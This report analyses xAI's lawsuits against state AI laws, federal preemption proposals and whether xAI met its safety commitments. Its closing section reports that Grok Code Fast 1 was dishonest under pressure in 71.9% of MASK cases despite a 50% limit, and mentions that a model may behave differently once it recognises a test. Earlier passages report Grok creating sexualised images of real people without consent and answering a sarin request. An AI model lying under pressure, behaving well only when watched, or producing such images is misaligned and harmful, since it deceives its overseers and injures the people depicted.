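xAI also objected to the law's breadth. It imagined a judge using AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades. The spreadsheet would be "content" that the judge used as a basis for hiring, though the AI had ranked nobody. The remaining claims were that the required disclosures compel speech, that the law regulates business outside Colorado, that its key terms are too vague, and that the diversity exemption violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

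### The answer to xAI

*Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law*, by Varghese, Baby and Stempel, reported that the Colorado attorney general's office declined to comment on the lawsuit. The state has not filed an answer to the complaint, so the best reply has to come from the statute, its supporters and existing case law.

A defense of the statute would probably begin by distinguishing an opinion from a decision about someone. The Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that the government can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign because the target is the discriminatory hiring and the effect on speech is incidental. Under the statute, Grok could still have told anyone that disparate-impact law is a mistake. The statute also excluded chatbots that only inform people and answer questions, provided their use policies prohibited discriminatory or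 harmful content and no one used them in a consequential decision.

xAI could also have dealt with much of the risk without retraining Grok for everyone. It wrote that every method of compliance would alter the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning, but it also cited researchers who reduce bias by changing the instructions a model receives. A company can give its business products different instructions from its public chatbot. xAI's consumer terms already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing, while its business terms contain no such express ban.

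The diversity exemption was narrower than xAI suggested. It applied only when the "sole purpose" was to expand the pool, which would cover a tool that advertised a job at more colleges but probably not one that chose whom to hire by race. It didn't name a favoured group, so a nursing school could have used it to attract more men. xAI is right that Colorado gave diversity a special status, but the exemption did not let companies discriminate however they liked in the final decision.

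xAI pointed to existing civil rights laws as a less restrictive alternative, because they "already prohibit intentional discrimination". Federal employment and housing law also covers some unintentional disparate impact, so Colorado's approach was less novel than this implies. Those laws mostly bind employers and landlords, however, who may have no idea how a supplier trained its model. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, said in 2024 that many algorithms have "biases baked in", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, likewise defended the law as protection against opaque systems that people can't hold to account.

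xAI's evidence about its competitors varies in quality. Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of the 1940s in a range of ethnicities, which is a fair example of a concern for diversity producing falsehoods. A blogger's test is much less convincing. The blogger asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to refuel a car, and only Grok's answer was to drive. xAI inferred an "eco-bias" in the others, but their answers may have missed that the car has to be at the station.

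xAI's claim that Grok is disinterested is also hard to accept in full. After Grok produced antisemitic output in July 2025, xAI removed an instruction telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. In its Colorado complaint, xAI quoted the same instruction, now part of Grok 4.1's prompt, as proof of the company's commitment to truth. The episode supports xAI's point that design choices shape what a model expresses, but gives the public little reason to trust those choices.

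The other claims looked weaker. The law covered only developers doing business in Colorado, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a broad rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. On vagueness, Cahill reports that xAI called three key terms undefined. The statute defines two of them, "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", at some length, but does not define the third, "historical discrimination".

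Colorado's own officials had criticized the law in terms xAI could use. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations, partly because it regulated results regardless of intent, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whom xAI was suing, had called it "really problematic". Their remarks are good evidence that the law needed changes, but they prove little about whether it was constitutional.

### The pause and the replacement law

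The Justice Department, which had set up a task force to fight state AI laws, joined the suit on 24 April. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the intervention the same day, without opposition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that it was the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. The department could intervene because xAI had made an equal-protection claim, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the federal government to join such a case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance.

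According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the department argued that the law compelled discrimination, because companies would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid unequal results. It also argued that the diversity exemption authorised discrimination. The first argument is plausible for a company that simply balances its numbers by race or sex. But a company can often reduce a disparity by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict good work, such as an employment gap, without treating any applicant differently because of race or sex.

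Also on 24 April, the parties asked the court to pause the case and enforcement of the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. Under his order, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado finalises rules under the law or its replacement. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterwards. As written, the order isn't limited to violations by xAI, and it also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session.

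Chung approved a pause that Colorado had agreed to, and found only that a delay would save effort and harm nobody involved. He did not decide whether any of xAI's claims was likely to succeed. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, gives xAI and the department too much credit by calling this the task force's first win and writing that the court "fully blocked" enforcement. In California, where the state opposed xAI, the company had asked for an injunction and lost.

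The legislature gave xAI much more. On 14 May, the day after its session ended, Governor Polis signed a law replacing SB 24-205. Jung describes the new framework as narrower, although he wrote in June as if Polis had yet to sign it. The original duties were to begin on 30 June, so Colorado never enforced them.

The rewrite was under way before xAI sued, though the lawsuit may have hurried legislators, especially once the federal government joined. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to revise the law in June 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once. On 17 March 2026, more than three weeks before the lawsuit, a working group convened by Polis proposed dropping the duty to mitigate discrimination and narrowing developers' disclosures. xAI acknowledged the proposal in its complaint.

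In mid-November the suit was still open, with no answer from Colorado, no motion for an injunction and no ruling on the merits. If xAI continues the suit, it will probably have to rewrite its complaint, because many of its arguments concern provisions the legislature has replaced.

### X's suits over election deepfakes

X had already sued two states over laws that regulate false images of politicians, California in November 2024 and Minnesota in April 2025. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block certain materially deceptive content about candidates, starting 120 days before an election, and to label some other fakes. Minnesota's law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a deepfake close to an election, without the subject's consent, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

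X's free-speech argument was that a platform facing a lawsuit or prosecution for leaving up a fake post, but no penalty for deleting a genuine one, will tend to delete whatever looks doubtful. Political satire is especially at risk because a moderator has to judge quickly whether viewers will get the joke. California exempted satire and parody, but X still had to decide what qualified.

The states also had a serious concern about fakes that mislead voters. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters heard a fake recording of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. The usual answer to false speech is more speech, but a candidate may have no time to reply to a fake that spreads the night before an election, and voters who think they heard the candidate's own voice may not believe the denial.

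X also relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Judge John Mendez accepted this argument in August 2025 and struck down AB 2655, so he did not have to decide whether that law also violated the First Amendment. He struck down a companion law, aimed at the people who spread election fakes, on free-speech grounds. In an earlier case, a satirist and a state legislator requested an injunction against Minnesota's law. A federal judge refused in January 2025, partly because the legislator had waited too long.

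Section 230 is much less useful to xAI as the maker of Grok. X can say that someone else created a fake image that a user uploads, but xAI's own system has produced at least part of any image Grok makes.

### The Take It Down Act and Grok's images

X took a different position on fake nude images. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. From May 2026, it also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senator Ted Cruz, the bill's sponsor, listed X among its corporate supporters. The listing puts X in favor of a federal removal duty, though it is less informative than a detailed statement.

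That support is compatible with X's election lawsuits. A fake nude of a private person adds nothing to political debate, and the victim can't undo the harm by posting a rebuttal. Civil liberties groups warned that a 48-hour deadline would make platforms delete lawful posts, which is close to X's argument against California. X seems to have considered that risk acceptable for intimate images.

Seven months after Trump signed the Act, X users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or less clothing, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December 2025. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those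 appeared to show children. The group was on bad terms with X, which had sued it in 2023, but The New York Times also estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

Not all of these images were illegal. The campaign group counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, while the Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct. The totals are not a count of crimes, though they do measure how readily Grok sexualised people, which is serious in itself.

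xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers, though the separate Grok app stayed open to others. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone, and that it would block such images elsewhere in Grok in places where they were illegal. Later that month, Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often with a warning that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models refused the same or similar requests.

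Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after the company offered assurances. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one two days later and then ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the material. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The investigations in the United States led to the suits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November. Ofcom also revealed a gap in British law in February, when it said that it was not investigating xAI over the standalone Grok service, because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots.

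### Minnesota's ban on nudification

In May 2026, Minnesota went further than the federal Act by regulating the tools themselves. HF 1606 bars developers and website operators from letting people create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. The company can be liable even if the user never publishes the image. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the state Senate passed the bill unanimously and that only one House member did not support it. A company could face a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims could sue for damages.

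xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that Minnesota had banned a type of image because of its content, and had done so in terms broad enough to catch lawful expression. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for Musk or for nudification apps, agreed that the law was not narrowly tailored. A ban on creation deserves more scrutiny than a ban on publication, because it also applies to images that nobody else will ever see. On the other hand, a removal request only helps a victim who knows about the picture, and usually after other people have seen it.

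xAI lost the early rulings because of its delay. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the court refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance weighed heavily in the state's favour. He didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim.

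xAI did better on appeal. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law while it considers the case. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so xAI has won time but no ruling that the ban is unconstitutional. It is nevertheless a clearer court victory than the one in Colorado, because Minnesota opposed the request.

In the appeal, xAI said that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. The company has also begun suing users it accuses of getting round those protections. xAI may well have improved its safeguards since January, and a company can change its filters faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But xAI's written policy did not stop Grok from producing these images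 on an enormous scale, and the company tightened its safeguards only after a public outcry began.

The refusals by rival models in Reuters' tests show that company safeguards can work, and make it hard for xAI to argue that nobody could have prevented the abuse. The law had not prevented it either. The Take It Down Act's criminal ban was in force in January, but it applies to people who knowingly publish such images, and platforms' duty to remove them had not begun. Even Minnesota's ban would have missed many of the pictures, because a fake image of a woman in a bikini need not show an intimate body part.

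## Silence on later safety bills, and the question of a single federal standard

xAI's lawsuits show which state laws it wants to stop. Its view of the laws most like SB 1047, the bill Musk endorsed, is much harder to establish. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers since Newsom's veto, and members of Congress have proposed replacing all three with a federal one.

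### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 adopted some recommendations from the experts Newsom had turned to after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, calls the bill "very light-touch". Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but the state doesn't set a standard for doing so.

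SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the June 2026 House draft does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and harm from a model that escapes control can count.

A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it recognises dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies and how it secures unreleased model weights. It must follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The internal-use summary is valuable because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public knows it exists.

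| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must describe how it decides |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Stolen model weights | An incident if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | An incident only if someone dies or is hurt |
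| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect: California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document even if no one is harmed. But the fine is small compared with the $49 million penalty that SB 1047 could have imposed for a first harmful violation involving Grok 4. Developers also write the frameworks they must follow, so a company that promises less can comply more easily.

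Legislators had already weakened the bill to meet objections. They dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Three business groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), still opposed the bill unless it was amended further. They complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million penalty and that a revenue threshold leaves out small companies with dangerous models. The second complaint is fair, and Newsom's experts had also warned against such thresholds.

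The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also required a safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones. These penalties didn't rise with the cost of training, whereas SB 1047's would have. New York amended the act before finalising it, so the amounts may have changed.

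Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Lori Trahan, one of the two representatives behind the main House proposals on AI, treats it as the same kind of law as the other two.

### Why SB 53 applies to xAI

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, so that model alone probably makes xAI a frontier developer.

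The full duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. xAI had $3.2 billion in 2025, so it meets the test for 2026 even without counting SpaceX's revenue. Some of the $3.2 billion presumably came from X, but the affiliate rule would count X's revenue even if another Musk company owned it. The rule also prevents xAI from escaping the duties by moving Grok into a small subsidiary.

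SB 53 therefore affects xAI more directly than SB 1047 did on the day Musk endorsed it, when the company probably had no model above the threshold.

### xAI's silence and its rivals' positions

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what AI companies had said about legislation and listed xAI as having no public stance on SB 53, the RAISE Act or federal preemption. Only the SB 53 entry was an update. The other two appear in a recap from that summer.

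The recap is incomplete. It also lists no public stance by xAI on the EU's AI Act, although by November the company had signed the code's safety chapter and called other parts of the Act harmful to innovation. The recap predates Illinois' SB 315, so it can't show whether xAI took a position on that bill.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 53's registered supporters and opponents in September 2025, and xAI's absence from both lists is some independent confirmation of its silence on the bill. But OpenAI, Google and Meta weren't listed either. Trade groups argued on behalf of some of these companies, and the Future of Life Institute identified several of the positions below that way.

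| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it | None listed | Opposed it in 2025, but prefers federal rules for frontier safety |
| OpenAI | None listed | None listed | Supported it |
| Google | TechNet, which represents it, opposed the bill | A group with ties to Google opposed it | Called for federal leadership on several issues |
| Meta | None listed | Opposed it through three affiliated groups | Supported it |
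| xAI | None listed | None listed | None listed |

A company marked "None listed" may still have resisted a bill. OpenAI has no entry for SB 53, but it wrote to Newsom urging California to align with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements. Meta has no entry either, but CCIA, one of the groups through which it opposed RAISE, also opposed SB 53 unless amended.

Anthropic was the only one of the five to register a position in its own name. It argued in its letter to legislators that competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes unless a law bound all of them. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

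xAI's silence on SB 53 was therefore fairly ordinary for a company in its position. Musk's is more surprising, since he had endorsed a stricter bill by the same senator a year earlier. The institute counted his 2024 post as xAI's position on SB 1047, so it would presumably have recorded a similar post about SB 53 if it had found one.

Musk may have stayed silent on SB 53 because his support seemed unnecessary. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, whereas SB 1047 faced open opposition from most of the industry. Alternatively, he may have thought the new bill too weak to be worth a post, or have changed his mind about state regulation. There is no good evidence for choosing between these explanations.

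xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 is a little more informative. The company filed it three days before SB 53 was due to take effect and challenged only AB 2013. xAI may have found SB 53 tolerable because developers can redact trade secrets, or simply thought AB 2013 an easier target.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The first of the recent attempts, led by Senator Ted Cruz in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, defeated it with an amendment (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The moratorium would have freed xAI from AB 2013 and Colorado's law. It would also have blocked any state law like SB 1047 without adding federal safety duties in its place, so someone who still held the view Musk expressed in 2024 had good reason to oppose it.

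In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It can ask a court to strike down a state law, though the order itself can't repeal one. The task force later joined xAI's Colorado case. Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has contested each of the administration's attempts to preempt state laws.

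In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the AI legislation it wanted. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but let states keep their general laws on children and consumers. The framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and relied on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Although it differs greatly from SB 1047, it also called for a ban on government pressure to alter AI-generated content, which is close to xAI's argument against Colorado three weeks later.

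In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The June 2026 House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte instead offered preemption in exchange for federal safety duties. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support this one. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists xAI among the companies the draft would cover.

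The draft would have displaced AB 2013, the law xAI is fighting in court. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the reason is that AB 2013 also binds small developers, whereas the draft would have concentrated transparency duties on frontier developers. Her office also wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, meaning that federal duties modelled on those laws would apply nationwide and state attorneys general could help enforce them.

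That wouldn't have settled xAI's other disputes. Minnesota's nudification ban, for example, would probably have survived, because the draft let states regulate how AI is used.

### The disputed scope of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act. Its clause on state law is narrower but harder to interpret. It bars only "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

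The word "new", read literally, might protect a law already in force, such as SB 53. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the statutes the clause is "aimed at". A court would look to the text before a sponsor's summary, and companies and states could spend years arguing over what the word means.

The summary doesn't name AB 2013. Since that law concerns training data and not catastrophic risk, it would probably survive, and xAI would lose the main relief the June draft had offered it. That outcome may not be final. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte thought the separate bills could be recombined for a December vote.

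It is also unclear how long the preemption would last. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, criticised a three-year freeze in the FRONTIER Act. The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and Trahan's summary of the later bill mentions no expiry date. If the bill has none, its preemption would be narrower but permanent, and Fiefia would have more reason to object.

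The FRONTIER Act's federal duties would be considerably heavier than SB 53's. It sorts frontier developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI, counting affiliates:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. It would need an annual compliance audit, and would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt.
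- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether its protections were adequate.

Whether xAI belongs in the top tier may depend on its parent, SpaceX. xAI's own 2025 revenue is below $5 billion, while SpaceX's is far above that. The remaining question is how much the group has spent on AI.

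*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, would give the outside organisation access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require it to report at least every six months. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order based on new findings.

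The FRONTIER Act is closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is, because it includes audits and a government power to stop a dangerous model. Someone who backed SB 1047 for its safety duties would have good reason to like the FRONTIER Act, but it is unclear whether Musk or xAI does.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined her rewrite, which would turn the preemption clause into a floor. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build its next models, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

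| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal safety duties | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Unenforceable |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but the task force can sue | None | A possible target |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that impose "undue burdens" | Left to existing agencies and industry standards | Unclear |
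| House draft, June 2026 | Those regulating how developers build models, for three years | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Displaced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | As above, plus emergency orders | Probably kept |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only less protective ones | As above, plus duties on AI-built AI | Probably kept |

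### The case for one national standard

The best argument for a national standard is that companies can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state. xAI trains one Grok and offers it across the country, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for everyone. The harms also cross state borders. Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but he accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

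A federal agency could also have more expertise, because it could spend more than most states could. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed raising the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, from $15 million to $100 million and letting it pay above normal government salaries.

At the December debate, CCIA head Matt Schruers said companies face conflicting requirements, citing online safety laws that require them to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He added that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and may leave some states altogether. He said the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

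*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so more than 90% of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption and that adoption raises output. The estimate does not measure compliance costs. CCIA's count of state AI bills is more useful. Legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131.

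But most of those 131 laws have little to do with frontier safety, where the states' requirements have so far been mostly compatible. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours to satisfy New York's 2025 text would also meet California's 15-day deadline. Companies can comply with several such laws, though it takes more work than complying with one.

### The case for state action

The obvious case for state action is that Congress hasn't acted. States can also try out rules that Congress may later adopt. Trahan's June draft, for example, took much of its safety section from the three state laws it would have replaced. Congress would have had much less state law to draw on if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

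States can also reduce duplication themselves. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, so that developers can comply with the state law by following them. This would give companies much of the benefit of a single standard, and the state law would remain in place if the federal rules were later weakened.

Butler argues there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws. In the December debate he said Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. His argument is persuasive for disclosure and incident reporting, where a company can usually follow the stricter rule. It is weaker for laws like the age-verification rules Schruers described, because a company may have to break one law while it waits for a court to decide.

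A broad preemption clause could also reach further than intended. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June warning that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year freeze in court. xAI's lawsuits make that worry reasonable, because a company willing to argue that a training-data summary is an unconstitutional taking would probably also test what counts as regulating "development".

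Utah's experience suggests that some supporters of a national standard may not want a strong one. Fiefia's 2026 bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Around the same time, the administration was preparing a national framework that relied on industry-led standards. If that framework replaced state law, a single standard would mean very few rules on catastrophic risk.

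The two sides are closer on frontier safety than they sound in their slogans. A strong federal law that set a floor would give Butler most of what he wants. It might also be an improvement for Schruers, if the federal duties were demanding enough that few states saw a reason to add to them. The two sides would then disagree mostly about laws like AB 2013 and Minnesota's, for which Congress has proposed no comparable federal duty.

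### Whether xAI's patchwork objection is support for preemption

xAI raised the patchwork objection in its Colorado complaint. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*, the company said that regulating state by state "in a patchwork across the country" can hamper innovation and deter competition. It also cited White House executive orders that criticised state-by-state regulation.

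The patchwork sentence closely resembles one in the statement Governor Polis issued when he signed the law in 2024, so xAI may have been quoting the governor against his own state. That would be good advocacy, but it would make the sentence weaker evidence of the company's own policy.

Even if the words are xAI's, they don't imply support for preemption, because a company can dislike having 50 sets of rules and still prefer them to none. OpenAI and Anthropic both used the word "patchwork" in letters about California's rules in 2025. OpenAI supported federal preemption, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed the attempts to override state laws.

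Most of xAI's legal claims would also apply to a similar federal law. The First Amendment and the ban on taking property without compensation limit Congress as well as the states. If California can't make xAI describe its training data because that would be compelled speech, Congress presumably can't either. Of the claims against Colorado, only the one about regulating business outside the state depends on the law being a state law.

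The complaint is still some evidence that xAI would welcome preemption. Its lawyers chose to cite the White House orders, and a sufficiently broad federal law would free the company from statutes it is fighting in court. But the versions that would help xAI most, such as the moratorium, offered little or nothing on safety. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would probably leave AB 2013 in force and give auditors access to xAI's records. The Colorado complaint doesn't indicate which of these two kinds of preemption xAI would support.

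The objection also fits poorly with Musk's support for a state bill in 2024, when OpenAI was arguing for leaving the matter to Congress.

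## Has xAI kept the safety commitments it signed?

xAI's silence on most safety bills leaves room for argument about what it believes. Its signed commitments are easier to test, because each one requires the company to publish or do something. xAI has produced most of the documents it promised, though often late, and in August 2025 it broke a limit that it had published six days earlier. Its latest public framework, from June 2026, contains no numerical risk limits, so outsiders now have less to test it against.

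| Commitment | Due | What xAI did | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Published a draft that covered only future models | Anyone |
| Revise the draft | May 2025 | Published the revision in August 2025 | Anyone |
| Keep to the revised framework's limit on dishonesty | Each release | Exceeded it with Grok Code Fast 1 | Anyone, using xAI's figures |
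| EU safety chapter | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Published a framework in the code's terms in June 2026 | Mainly the AI Office |
| SB 53: publish a framework | 1 January 2026 | Published one dated 30 December 2025 | Anyone |
| SB 53: report on each new frontier model | By release | Apparently late for Grok 4.5, disputed for Grok 4.6 | Anyone |
| White House accord: outside auditor and other controls | No legal deadline | Signed on 29 September 2026 | The auditor |

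### The Seoul commitments

xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later. *New voluntary commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the main promise. Each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below that level. No law backed any of this.

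xAI (2025) met the deadline only in form. Its framework carried the date 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, but it was a draft for "future models not currently in development". It therefore didn't cover the Grok models already on the market, or Grok 3, which came out that month. xAI planned to publish an update within three months, which would have been by 10 May. xAI (2025) dated the revision 20 August, more than three months late.

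In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but had published no system card, the safety report that developers normally issue with a new model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, over a month after the release.

AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety practices, reported in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails in July. About a week after xAI said it had added some, the model still answered a direct request for a way to make the nerve agent sarin, though it later began refusing. The watchdog couldn't reconcile this with xAI's report that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, and suspected that the company's test questions were unrealistic.

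### The limit xAI broke

Under the August framework, xAI could deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry and was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. xAI used the MASK condition as its limit for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In one example, the model is first asked whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. It then plays a marketing assistant at the zoo, and a tourist asks the same question. If the two answers conflict, the test counts that as a lie.

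AI Lab Watch argued that this has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. Going along with a marketing job doesn't mean a model is pursuing its own goals, and a model with hidden goals might behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. AI Lab Watch also thought 50% was far too lenient. Both criticisms seem right. xAI itself acknowledged in its December 2025 framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

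xAI exceeded the limit with its next release. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said it might have raised the rate by training the model to answer every query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. It saw no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant.

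The explanation is a reasonable argument about the model's danger, especially since the model scored below Grok 4 on every test of hazardous knowledge that xAI ran. But it doesn't justify the release under the framework, which made no exception for coding models. xAI also wrote in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat.

The Information reported the breach a month later and quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, as saying xAI was "trying to do so quietly". His criticism is partly fair, because xAI published and discussed the figure but didn't mention that its own limit was 50%. xAI could not be penalized for the breach under SB 53, which was not yet in force.

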